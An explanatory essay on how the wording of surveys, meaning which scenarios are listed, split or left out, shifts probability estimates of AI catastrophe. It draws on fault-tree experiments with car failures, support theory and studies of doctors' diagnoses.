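# How listing, splitting and omitting scenarios changes probability estimates for AI outcomes

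## What is being asked when someone is asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe?

Many of the numbers cited in the debate over AI's dangers come from surveys of experts. Researchers ask computer scientists, professional forecasters or policy specialists how probable it is that AI will cause a catastrophe, then publish an average or median. That figure depends on what the respondents believe about AI and on how the question is laid out: which scenarios it names, which it groups under a single heading, and which it leaves under "other" or omits. Psychologists have studied such effects since the 1970s, mostly with everyday subjects such as cars that will not start, and have found that a more detailed list can change the answer even when the event being judged stays the same.

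### A degree of belief

"Probability" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes between the support evidence gives a claim, a person's confidence in the claim, and a physical tendency, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay. A survey about AI catastrophe records respondents' confidence, which philosophers call subjective probability.

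The traditional way to define such a probability is with a bet. Someone's probability for an event is 10% if 10 cents is the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Nobody would be alive to collect on a bet on human extinction, so the usual solution is to use the price that the person considers fair, whether or not anyone trades a ticket.

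Elicitation means asking people for probabilities by a set procedure, such as a survey or a structured interview. The European Food Safety Authority relies on expert judgement where data are lacking. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) lists the required steps, which start with a well-defined question and include choosing the experts, reviewing the evidence and guarding against psychological biases.

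AI surveys vary in procedure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and gave different questions to different random subsets. When asked about a technical milestone, half the respondents gave the probability that it would arrive by a stated year, and the other half gave the year by which its arrival would have a stated probability. When asked about the long-run effects of advanced AI, respondents divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings in a series of anonymous rounds and may revise them after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. The study's 272 experts judged 24 AI risks, and divided their probability for each risk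 they rated among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

Researchers then reduce the answers to one. They usually take the simple average or the median (the middle answer when all are lined up by size), according to Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*.

The question is already hard to define well because "catastrophe" has no standard meaning. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, it covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democratic norms. Grace and colleagues asked several questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. A software failure that caused more than $100 billion in losses would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second. The Delphi team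 acknowledge that, even under one definition, two experts may picture quite different routes to the same threshold.

### Nothing to check the answer against

An insurer can estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, a comparison group that statisticians call a reference class. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction by AI has no useful reference class. In their view, past animal extinctions and industrial revolutions are poor substitutes because they provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them. They also say that AI extinction lacks a physical model like the one for asteroid strikes, which astronomers use to extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the large ones that nobody has witnessed.

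A good track record on other questions does little to show whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of very rare events. Forecasting researchers use measures such as the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, but it barely penalises exaggeration when events are very rare. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never states a probability below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. To be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster score better, researchers would need on the order of a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score, and about a hundred million under a logarithmic scoring rule.

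Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, uses a die to show that the question can have several answers. In Lohn (2026), *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a player has seen three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three sides, the probability of a star is one in three. Her confidence in a star, based only on firm evidence, is one in six, because she has seen a star on one of the six sides. The plausibility of a star is four in six, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance, so a single figure for catastrophe could express any of these three judgements. He cites a study in which a group of sceptics gave a figure of 0.1% and a group of worried forecasters gave 25%.

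Discussion does not reliably close such gaps. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), subject specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) argued for four months, with incentives for good arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's views.

With no outcomes to score, one of the few tests left is whether a person's answers agree with each other. This test is weak, because someone can be perfectly consistent and wildly wrong, but anybody can run it today using only elementary probability theory.

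### One event under two descriptions

Options are mutually exclusive when no two of them can both be true, and exhaustive when at least one of them must be true. A set of options with both properties is a partition. The outcomes in the survey by Grace and colleagues, from extremely good to extremely bad, are meant to form a partition, which is why the answers had to add up to 100%. Each named option is a branch. The residual category, usually labelled "other", holds everything not named, and a list of scenarios is rarely exhaustive without one.

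For exclusive events, probabilities add:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

Under the additivity rule, one of the axioms of standard probability theory, the chance that one of several mutually exclusive outcomes happens is the sum of their individual chances. On a fair die, the chances of a two, a four and a six are each 1/6, so the chance of an even number is 3/6.

Suppose someone is asked for the probability that a roll of a die gives an even number, and then for the probability that the same roll gives a two, a four or a six. The wording differs, but both questions describe the same event, because any roll that satisfies one description satisfies the other. They should therefore get the same probability, even if the die isn't fair. Someone who suspects that it is loaded may say 40%, but she should give that answer to both questions.

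Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the example of "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". The short form is a packed description and the long form an unpacked one. If people judge the probability differently only because the description names the parts, the difference is an unpacking effect. Such effects are common enough that Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a theory in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves.

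Someone who gives two different probabilities for the same event, and will bet at those odds, can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose a respondent puts 10% on an AI catastrophe, then 8% on a catastrophe through misuse and 7% on one through any other AI-related cause, with every catastrophe counted under exactly one of the two causes. An opponent buys a ticket from her for 10 cents that pays a dollar if any AI catastrophe occurs, and sells her dollar tickets on the two parts for a total of 15 cents. If a catastrophe occurs, the dollar she owes on the whole cancels the dollar she collects on one of the parts. If none occurs, no ticket pays. Either way she has lost 5 cents. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the subjective view of probability, observed that such a person's choices would depend on how the options were presented, "which would be absurd".

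Philosophers have objected to this argument as a proof of what rationality demands. Even if they are right, the survey has a problem, because this respondent has given both 10% and 15% as the probability of an AI catastrophe, and readers have no reason to prefer either.

### What a longer list can change

Not every difference between a short question and a long one is an error of this kind. Suppose a questionnaire defines "an AI catastrophe" as more than a million deaths, and a respondent gives it a probability of 10%. The same respondent gives 15% when the question becomes "a catastrophe through misuse of AI, through loss of control over AI, or through any other AI-related cause". At least three things could explain the increase.

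The list may only have split a category that she already had in mind. In that case, she had considered misuse, loss of control and the remaining scenarios the first time. Only the number of listed items has changed, yet her answer has changed by half. This is plainly an error. She is judging the same event on the same considerations, so at least one of her two numbers must differ from what she thinks, but the error doesn't show which.

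Or the list may have reminded her of a scenario she had overlooked. Perhaps she had pictured only a machine that escapes its makers, and the word "misuse" made her think of a terrorist with an engineered virus. The event is still the same, but she now has a fuller view of it and would be foolish to stick to 10% just to be consistent. The error was in her first answer, since an ideal reasoner would have remembered the virus unprompted. The new figure may be better, but she may also now give the virus more weight than it deserves. Experiments with fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, provide evidence about how much people overlook in this way.

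The list may also have changed the event being estimated. Adding "or permanent authoritarian rule built on AI surveillance" extends the question to outcomes that need not involve any deaths. An event that contains another is at least as probable, and usually more probable, so a rise from 10% to 15% may be correct. Deleting "or through any other AI-related cause" narrows the event, so the estimate should fall unless the respondent considers those other causes negligibly likely. A survey designer can make such changes by accident, since examples added "for clarity" may widen the event for respondents who had read it narrowly, or narrow it for those who take the examples as a complete list.

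A shift in the answers doesn't show that anyone made an error until we know what caused it, and we can seldom tell that from the figures. Koehler and colleagues allow that unpacking may work through memory, by bringing back overlooked possibilities, or through attention, by making known ones more prominent. In surveys of AI researchers, it can also be unclear which event respondents have in mind. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group when machines could do so for every occupation. The forecasts were about 70 years apart, although the two conditions sound almost identical. The researchers could not say whether respondents had reacted to the wording, to the questions about particular occupations that preceded one version, or to what they took to be different events.

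### Panels and overlapping risks

Two further complications, unrelated to psychology, can make published figures look inconsistent even when every respondent has answered without error.

The first comes from medians. Suppose three experts judge two exclusive routes to catastrophe, and each of them adds correctly:

| | Misuse | Any other AI-related cause | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
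| Expert 2 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Expert 3 | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Mean | 7% | 7% | 14% |

The medians of the parts sum to 20%, yet the median for the whole is 11%. A reader who saw only the medians would conclude that the panel inflates risks when it considers them one by one, though no member does. The discrepancy arises because different experts can give the median answer to different questions. The medians of the parts can also sum to less than the median for the whole. If the three experts had answered 10% and 1%, 1% and 10%, and 1% and 1%, the medians of the parts would sum to only 2%, against 11% for the whole.

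*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that with linear pooling, which includes simple averaging, averaging everyone's answers for the whole gives the same figure as averaging their answers for each part and then adding. Logarithmic pooling, which averages on a multiplicative scale, lacks this property. Even simple averages are guaranteed to add up this way only if the same people answered all the questions. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, who published means, experts gave probabilities only for the risks within their own expertise, so the means for cyberattacks and unemployment come from different groups of people.

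The other complication is overlap. Additivity in its simple form applies to exclusive events, and for the rest one has to subtract what the events share:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

A fair die has a 1/2 chance of showing an odd number and a 1/2 chance of showing a number below four. The chance that at least one of these happens is 4/6, because one and three belong to both groups and their shared 2/6 must be subtracted from the sum. Risks from AI overlap similarly. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", two of their 24 headings. Separate disasters can also both occur, since a ruinous cyberattack in one year does not rule out mass unemployment in the next. The probabilities of risks like these may therefore correctly add up to more than the probability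 that at least one of them happens, and with enough headings to more than 100%.

A headline figure of 5% or 20% reflects choices about which scenarios to list, whether they could overlap, and whether to report a mean or a median. The practical question is how much of a published AI risk figure is due to the list of scenarios used to produce it.

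## Do people notice when causes are missing from a list?

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein deleted causes from a fault tree for a car that fails to start, without telling the people who used it. College students and experienced garage mechanics both made far too little allowance for the missing causes.

Engineers draw fault trees to foresee how a system might fail and to find the cause once it has. The trees also guide people who estimate the probability of each type of failure, according to Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), a review of the wider research programme that the US Defense Department was funding. If people rely on a tree to decide what to consider, their estimates may also omit any cause missing from it.

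### The car that fails to start

The full tree had six named branches: insufficient battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective fuel system, a defective ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism. More specific causes appeared beneath them. The seventh branch was a residual category, "all other problems".

A pruned tree is a fault tree from which someone has removed branches without telling the respondent. One pruned version, called the battery tree here, kept the branches for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. Another, the ignition tree, kept those for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Both kept a branch for all other problems.

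*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprints the instructions along with the results. Students had to think of problems serious enough to delay a trip by at least a minute, then estimate how many of every 100 such delays came from each branch. Their numbers had to add up to 100. Every student's sheet included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

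A named branch covers the same causes on every tree, so its share should not depend on what else the tree names. "All other problems" is different. When the ignition branch disappears, ignition faults become "other" problems, and the residual category should grow by exactly their share. The average estimates, in cases out of 100, were as follows:

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Battery tree (29 students) | Ignition tree (26 students) |
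|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

The correct residual for the battery tree comes from the full-tree column, by adding the starting system, the ignition system and mischief to the original "other":

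19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8

The students who saw the battery tree gave 14.0. Their residual category should have been six times as large as on the full tree and was not quite twice as large. For the ignition tree, the missing branches were the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems:

26.4 + 19.3 + 7.6 + 7.8 = 61.1

Here the students gave 22.7, about three times the full-tree figure, when it should have been nearly eight times.

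Someone who completely forgot the missing branches would divide all 100 cases among the headings still shown. The battery tree showed four headings, which accounted for 61.1 cases in 100 on the full tree. Scaling them up to 100 would raise "all other problems" from 7.8 to 7.8 ÷ 0.611, or 12.8. The students put it at 14.0, barely better than complete forgetting. On the ignition tree, complete forgetting would give 16.7. The students' figure of 22.7 was some way above that, but still far below the 61.1 that would fully account for the missing branches.

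These comparisons use the full-tree group's answers as the standard rather than repair records, and those students may have been quite wrong about cars. The experiment shows that the same population gives incompatible answers depending on the diagram. Different students saw different trees, so chance could explain some of the discrepancy, but it could hardly explain a gap of more than 30 cases in 100. A second study produced the same pattern.

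That second study also found that people who had seen a pruned tree judged a starting failure from any cause less likely than people who had seen the full tree did. This result matters more for AI than the shares do, because people surveyed about the overall probability of an AI catastrophe are answering the same kind of question. The shares concern delays that have already happened, so a missing branch can only move cases from one heading to another. An overall probability has no fixed total to divide, so forgotten causes can be left out of the estimate entirely.

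### Garage mechanics

Students might do badly because they know little about cars. Fischhoff and colleagues therefore repeated the task with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the battery tree.

On the full tree the mechanics had a distinctly different view of why cars fail. They blamed the battery for 41.0 cases in 100 and the ignition system for 24.8, with 10.8 for the starting system, 9.6 for the fuel system, 5.1 for other engine problems, 2.5 for mischief and 6.0 for everything else. On the battery tree, then, their residual category should have received:

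10.8 + 24.8 + 2.5 + 6.0 = 44.1

The residual category received 21.5 cases. Richards Heuer reported this result to intelligence analysts in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) describes as a classic. He wrote that the mechanics increased the residual category only half as much as they should have, which slightly overstates the increase. The category reached 49% of its proper size, but that includes the 6 cases it had before any branches were removed. It grew by 15.5 cases when it should have grown by 38.1, which is 41% of the correct increase.

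The same calculation for all three pruned groups, again in cases out of 100, gives:

| | Students, battery tree | Students, ignition tree | Mechanics, battery tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the removed branches on the full tree | 39.0 | 53.3 | 38.1 |
| "All other" if people forgot them completely | 12.8 | 16.7 | 9.7 |
| "All other" as people judged it | 14.0 | 22.7 | 21.5 |
| "All other" as it should have been | 46.8 | 61.1 | 44.1 |
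| Actual increase as a share of the correct increase | 16% | 28% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to deletions as lay people, but the difference in their figures is larger than that suggests. On the same battery tree, the mechanics made 41% of the correct adjustment and the students 16%. Measured from the result expected if people had completely forgotten the deleted causes, the mechanics covered about a third of the distance to the right answer and the students about 4%. Expertise seems to have helped a good deal, but the mechanics still left more than half of the missing share unaccounted for.

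The mechanics' groups were small, however. If one mechanic in the group of 16 had written 80 instead of 20 for "all other problems", the group's average would have risen by almost four cases. The 44.1 used for comparison comes from only 13 people. The shortfall is so large that the finding is reasonably secure, but the 41% is only a rough estimate.

### More detail, and one branch shown as two

The experiments varied two other features of the tree, one of which was the amount of detail. Listing more specific causes under the branches had small effects, whether the researchers did it for the whole tree or for only a few branches. Apparently, the name of a branch, such as "fuel system defective", was enough for people to estimate how troublesome it would look with the individual faults listed.

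The number of branches mattered more. In one example, the researchers split the causes listed under the ignition system into two branches, ignition and distribution system. People attributed about 30% more failures to a set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. At that rate, a branch that gets 20 cases in 100 would get a total of 26 if split in two, and the other branches would lose six between them.

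Unlike a pruned tree, a tree with a split branch omits nothing, though the new heading could still have reminded someone of a fault not on the list. But if extra detail beneath a heading makes little difference, reminders of that sort probably explain only a small part of the 30%. Most of it looks like a response to the layout. (Support theory treats the effects of pruning and splitting as two cases of one phenomenon, and a competing account has people start from an equal share for every branch.)

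Survey designers can easily split AI risks in the same way. Replacing "misuse of AI" with "misuse by governments" and "misuse by criminals or terrorists" adds no new scenarios. Going by the car experiment, respondents asked to divide 100% would still give the two kinds of misuse a higher total than they would have given misuse as a single item. The 30% does not show which of the two answers is more accurate.

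### Forgotten, misfiled, or presumed unimportant

Three explanations for the small residual category have attracted most of the attention, and they differ on whether the respondents did anything wrong.

Fischhoff and his co-authors attributed this to the availability heuristic, which is people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The heuristic usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples hard to recall. Slovic and colleagues quote research on people who live on flood plains, who seem not to worry about losses greater than those from floods they have recently experienced. Similarly, the label "ignition system" reminds people of spark plugs, but "all other problems" brings no particular cause to mind, so they recall few of the causes it covers and conclude that those causes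 are rare.

Hirt and Castellan, in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (1988), suggested that people may instead redefine the remaining categories to include causes from the missing ones. Suppose a driver turns the key and hears only a click because the battery is flat. On the full tree she would file this under "battery charge", but if that branch is missing, she could sensibly file it under "starting system". She hasn't forgotten the flat battery, but she has put it somewhere the researchers did not expect, so their figure for the correct residual is too high for her. This explanation is called ambiguity because it depends on causes that could reasonably belong to more than one branch.

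There is weak evidence of this in the students' answers. Someone who had forgotten the missing branches would raise the estimates for all the remaining ones by the same factor. On the battery tree that factor is 1.6, and the estimates for the battery, fuel and other-engine branches rose by factors of 1.6, 1.6 and 1.5. On the ignition tree the factor is 2.1, but the estimate for the ignition system rose by a factor of 2.4 and the one for mischief by only 1.4. This is roughly the pattern to expect if some students counted battery or fuel problems under "ignition", since few people would attribute a flat battery to mischief. But the group had only 26 students, so the difference could also be noise.

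People may also trust a diagram because it comes from a researcher, and assume that it includes the important causes and that any missing ones must be rare. The instructions encouraged this assumption by describing the pruned tree as showing "three major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting. A student who believed this would have had a good reason to keep her estimate for "all other problems" low, and the researchers who misled her would be at fault.

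Separating these explanations requires changing or observing one factor at a time, which Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to do in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. To test credibility, they varied how believable the cover story was. If people keep the residual category small because they trust the tree's author, they should make it larger when the tree seems less trustworthy. To test availability, they separately observed which causes people generated, which shows what comes to mind regardless of where people would file it. To test ambiguity, they observed how people sorted causes into categories, which shows where a cause goes regardless of whether anyone would have remembered it.

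Russo and Kolzow found the most support for availability as an explanation, and they conclude that it is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. Ambiguity in the causes or categories adds to the problem when the tree's designers cannot remove it. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree should look like, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the shortfall in the residual category to credibility.

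The result on credibility is perhaps the most useful of the three for the argument about AI surveys. If people had given unlisted causes a low probability because they trusted the author, that would have been a sensible inference from a misleading diagram, and honest survey designers would have had little to worry about. Trust might still matter more in AI surveys than it did in Russo and Kolzow's experiment, because most adults have some experience of cars to compare with a diagram, while fewer can independently judge a list of AI scenarios written by specialists.

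Ambiguous headings can keep the residual category small even when respondents haven't overlooked anything. An AI-assisted biological weapon fits two of Saeri and colleagues' headings, so if one were deleted, respondents would count the weapon under the other. Defining the headings more carefully can reduce this problem, but it won't help a respondent who never thinks of the weapon.

### Writing down more causes first

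If forgetting is the main problem, it might help to have people search their memories for causes before they give any numbers. *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (Dubé-Rioux and Russo, 1988) examined this remedy, and studied professional managers where earlier work had studied students and mechanics. Having people generate extra causes also helps test whether forgetting is the explanation. Writing down more causes should help a manager who has forgotten them, but it gives her no reason to change her answer if she had remembered them and counted them under a branch still on the list.

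Work from the same research programme as the original fault-tree study suggests that listing remembered examples does not reliably improve estimates. A Decisions and Designs report describes experiments by Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff in which people estimated the sizes of categories. In one task, the availability of examples predicted people's estimates better than true category size did, and listing every example they could remember improved the estimates. In another task, availability did not predict the estimates, and listing examples did not change their accuracy. According to the report, listing may make people more confident without making them more accurate in cases where it does not work.

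Trying to think of causes can even push people's estimates for the residual category in the wrong direction. In one of the four experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who generated fewer reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a larger share than people who generated more. Participants apparently took the difficulty of coming up with many reasons as a sign that few were left. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth cause may therefore expect fewer others than someone who easily thinks of two, even though she has already found ten.

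Whether people notice missing causes seems to depend on how much they know about the subject. Later experiments in the same paper indicate that people with little knowledge judge by how easily they recalled causes, while people with more knowledge judge by the causes they recalled. In another of its experiments, people who knew more were more accurate than people who knew less but still failed to adjust fully for the omitted categories, which is consistent with the mechanics' figures.

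Asking questionnaire respondents to "list any other scenarios you can think of" may work as intended with knowledgeable people, but asking less knowledgeable people for many scenarios may make them think the "other" category is nearly empty. Neither group can list a cause they have never encountered or imagined.

### From cars to AI

A mechanic with 15 years' experience has seen many cars that will not start and has learned how often the cause is unexpected, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. If knowledge of a subject makes people less likely to overlook missing causes, this lack of experience should make the problem worse in AI surveys. Respondents would probably assign too little probability to "other", and a survey with a short list of scenarios would probably produce a lower overall probability than one with a fuller list.

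This inference extends a finding from one subject to another, and it covers only the direction of the effect. Neither the students' 16% nor the mechanics' 41% can be used as a correction factor for AI. It is also unclear which group AI researchers resemble. They know how the systems work, as mechanics know engines, but they have no record of catastrophic failures to show them how common each cause is.

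Slovic and colleagues provide some support from other new technologies, collecting cases in which experts missed a route to disaster. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for supposedly independent safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. Critics of nuclear risk assessments pointed out that leaving out a pathway makes the estimated risk too low. These cases were all selected from systems that went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often experts leave out something important. But they are closer to the situation with AI than a student overlooking the ignition system, because the experts themselves missed the cause.

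That difference limits what any AI version of the experiment could find. Fischhoff and his colleagues knew which branches they had removed and could look up those branches' shares on the full tree. Researchers studying AI can compare a longer list with a shorter one to measure how much people neglect known scenarios, but they can't measure how much probability belongs to scenarios no one has thought of, because there is no full tree for AI.

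The effect may also be weaker for AI, or even reversed. Some scenarios, such as machines escaping human control, are so famous that respondents would hardly forget them if they were missing, especially researchers who have spent years arguing about them. Deleting such a scenario might matter less than deleting a less famous one, such as the gradual failure of institutions that have come to depend on AI. Some respondents may also deliberately assign a large share to "other" to allow for their own ignorance, because nothing like this has happened before, whereas drivers have less reason to do so with a car.

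According to Slovic and colleagues, discussing an unlikely hazard may also make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence says, by making it easier to imagine. They imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about burying nuclear waste in a salt bed by going through all the ways radioactivity might escape and explaining how improbable each one is. The audience may leave thinking mainly about how many ways there were. A long list of AI scenarios could have the same effect, so even if a short list produces too low an estimate, a longer one may produce an estimate that is too high.

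On balance, the evidence suggests that respondents to AI surveys will give too little probability to "other", especially when the omitted scenarios are ones they seldom discuss. A low estimate for "other" is therefore weak evidence that the list included everything important.

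## Why can describing an event in more detail make it seem more probable?

Support theory, published by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994, explains both why people neglect causes that are deleted from a fault tree and why they blame a branch more when it is split into several. In each case, a cause seems to have more evidence behind it when the description names it. The theory includes a formula that can predict whether an estimate will rise or fall when a question names more possibilities or fewer.

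### From evidence to a percentage

Tversky and Koehler attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they call hypotheses. Each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for the event as described. Support can come from data or from a loose impression. Koehler and colleagues give the examples of judging a possible homicide by the local homicide rate, and judging whether Jim studies engineering by how closely he resembles the stereotype of an engineering student.

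Write s(A) for the support for description A and s(B) for the support for description B. If exactly one of the two is true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The units of support are arbitrary, because doubling both numbers leaves the answer unchanged. Asking about B instead puts s(B) on top of the same fraction:

P(B rather than A) = s(B) / (s(A) + s(B))

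These fractions add up to 1 whatever the supports are, so the theory predicts that the probabilities a person gives a claim and its opposite will add up to 100% as long as the wording of both stays fixed. Someone who gives "an AI catastrophe" 10% should give "no AI catastrophe" 90%. Inconsistencies appear when either is reworded.

Suppose a respondent assigns a support of 1 to "an AI catastrophe" and 9 to "no AI catastrophe", which makes her probability of a catastrophe 1/10, or 10%. If the question is reworded to list the kinds of catastrophe, and she assigns the list a support of 2, her probability rises to 2/11, about 18%. If the question instead keeps "an AI catastrophe" as a single phrase but lists reasons why there might not be one (effective regulation, better safety techniques, slow technical progress, or anything else), and this raises her support for the alternative from 9 to 12,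 her probability of a catastrophe falls from 10% to 1/13, about 8%.

| What the question lists | Support for a catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Kinds of catastrophe | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Reasons for no catastrophe | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| Both | 2 | 12 | 14% |

All four questions are about the same event. A questionnaire that lists both sides does not return her estimate to 10%, because one list happened to add proportionally more support than the other. The formula only describes how people turn impressions into percentages, and those impressions may be too weak or too strong however the question is worded.

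### One question about a list, or one question for each item

Tversky and Koehler originally assumed that a list has exactly as much support as its items have when people judge them one at a time. Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, relaxed this assumption, because people sometimes give a list less support than its items would get separately. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, write the revised rule as follows, where A1 and A2 are exclusive parts that together make up A:

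s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

They illustrate these inequalities with the prediction that Joe will fly to Miami this year, which is the packed description, A. The unpacked description is that he will fly there for business or for pleasure. According to the left-hand inequality, naming the two purposes gives the prediction at least as much support, and usually more. According to the right-hand inequality, support usually rises further if people judge the business trip and the holiday separately and someone else adds up the results. Koehler and his co-authors suggest that people given a list form one overall impression of it instead of evaluating each item and adding up the results.

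In the invented example, suppose that the support of 2 consists of 1.2 for a catastrophe through misuse and 0.8 for one through any other AI-related cause. Under the 1994 version, a question that lists both would have a support of 2, so the answer would be 18%. Under the 1997 version, the same question could have any support from 1 to 2, so the answer could be anywhere from 10% to 18%.

If the survey asks about each cause in its own question, and the support for the alternative stays at 9 each time, the respondent gives misuse a probability of 1.2/10.2, or about 12%, and the rest 0.8/9.8, or about 8%. These add up to about 20%, twice the probability she gives when asked about a catastrophe as a whole. Psychologists call it subadditivity when people judge an event less probable than the sum of the probabilities they give its mutually exclusive parts separately.

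For three ways of asking about the same event, the theory predicts that a single packed question will produce the lowest estimate, a single question with a list will produce the same estimate or a higher one, and adding up the answers to separate questions will produce the highest. This ranking usually holds, but *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found that extra detail can also make an event seem less likely.

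### Could the list simply be a hint?

*Support Theory* reports that people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". The two descriptions cover the same deaths, since "other natural causes" includes every natural cause not named.

Respondents might reasonably take the mention of heart disease as a sign that it kills many people, since researchers seldom mention things at random. Tversky and Koehler tested this explanation by letting chance choose the question. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. Someone whose number ends in 3 knows that the researcher did not pick three children because it is common. Each couple fits at most one digit, so the average estimates for the ten digits should add up to no more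 than 100%, but they added up to more.

This is good evidence that hints are not the whole explanation, but guessing errors could also contribute. Very few couples have eight or nine children. When the true share is close to zero, a careless guess can be far too high but only slightly too low, so these errors alone would push the total up. The same problem could affect surveys that ask for separate estimates of many improbable AI scenarios.

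Tversky and Koehler also found stronger subadditivity when people judged probabilities, such as the chance that a particular person died of cancer, than when they judged frequencies, such as the percentage of all deaths caused by cancer. A plausible reason is that people think of different kinds of cases when they consider a large group, but of a single typical story when they consider one person.

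Asking for frequencies does not remove the effect, however. The students and mechanics who judged the fault trees estimated cases out of 100 and still neglected the missing branches. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* reports that when people judged how often things had happened in their own lives, their estimates for specific events added up to more than their estimate for the wider category, even when those events made up only part of it. No hidden information could justify those answers, since part of a category cannot contain more events than the whole. Questions about AI catastrophe usually concern a single future event, so they are closer to the probability questions, where the effect was stronger.

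### Doctors

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested several groups of doctors, who estimate probabilities as part of their work. The paper compares the unpacking effect to the measured length of a coastline, which increases as the map becomes more detailed.

Their first group was 59 house officers (doctors in hospital training posts) at Stanford. They all read about a 22-year-old actress who had come to an emergency department after 12 hours of pain in her lower right abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told everyone that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%.

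On the short list, "none of the above" received an average of 50%. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69%, although they cover the same possibilities. The estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, while the estimate for ectopic pregnancy, calculated by subtraction, fell from 19% to 15%, a smaller proportional drop.

This is a medical version of the pruned fault tree, and the doctors allowed more for the missing possibilities than the mechanics did. Their residual category was 72% of the size implied by the longer list, compared with 49% for the mechanics. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but few of these doctors can have forgotten appendicitis, the most obvious missing diagnosis, because pain in the lower right of the abdomen is a textbook sign of it. The longer list may have reminded them of the other two missing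 diagnoses, or made all three more prominent. The result also fits the rival explanation that people start by giving each option an equal share, since one group had three options and the other had six.

The next experiment makes forgetting a much less likely explanation. Redelmeier and his co-authors gave 52 experienced physicians at Tel Aviv University the case of a 67-year-old retired farmer admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of just one of four outcomes, chosen at random:

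| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

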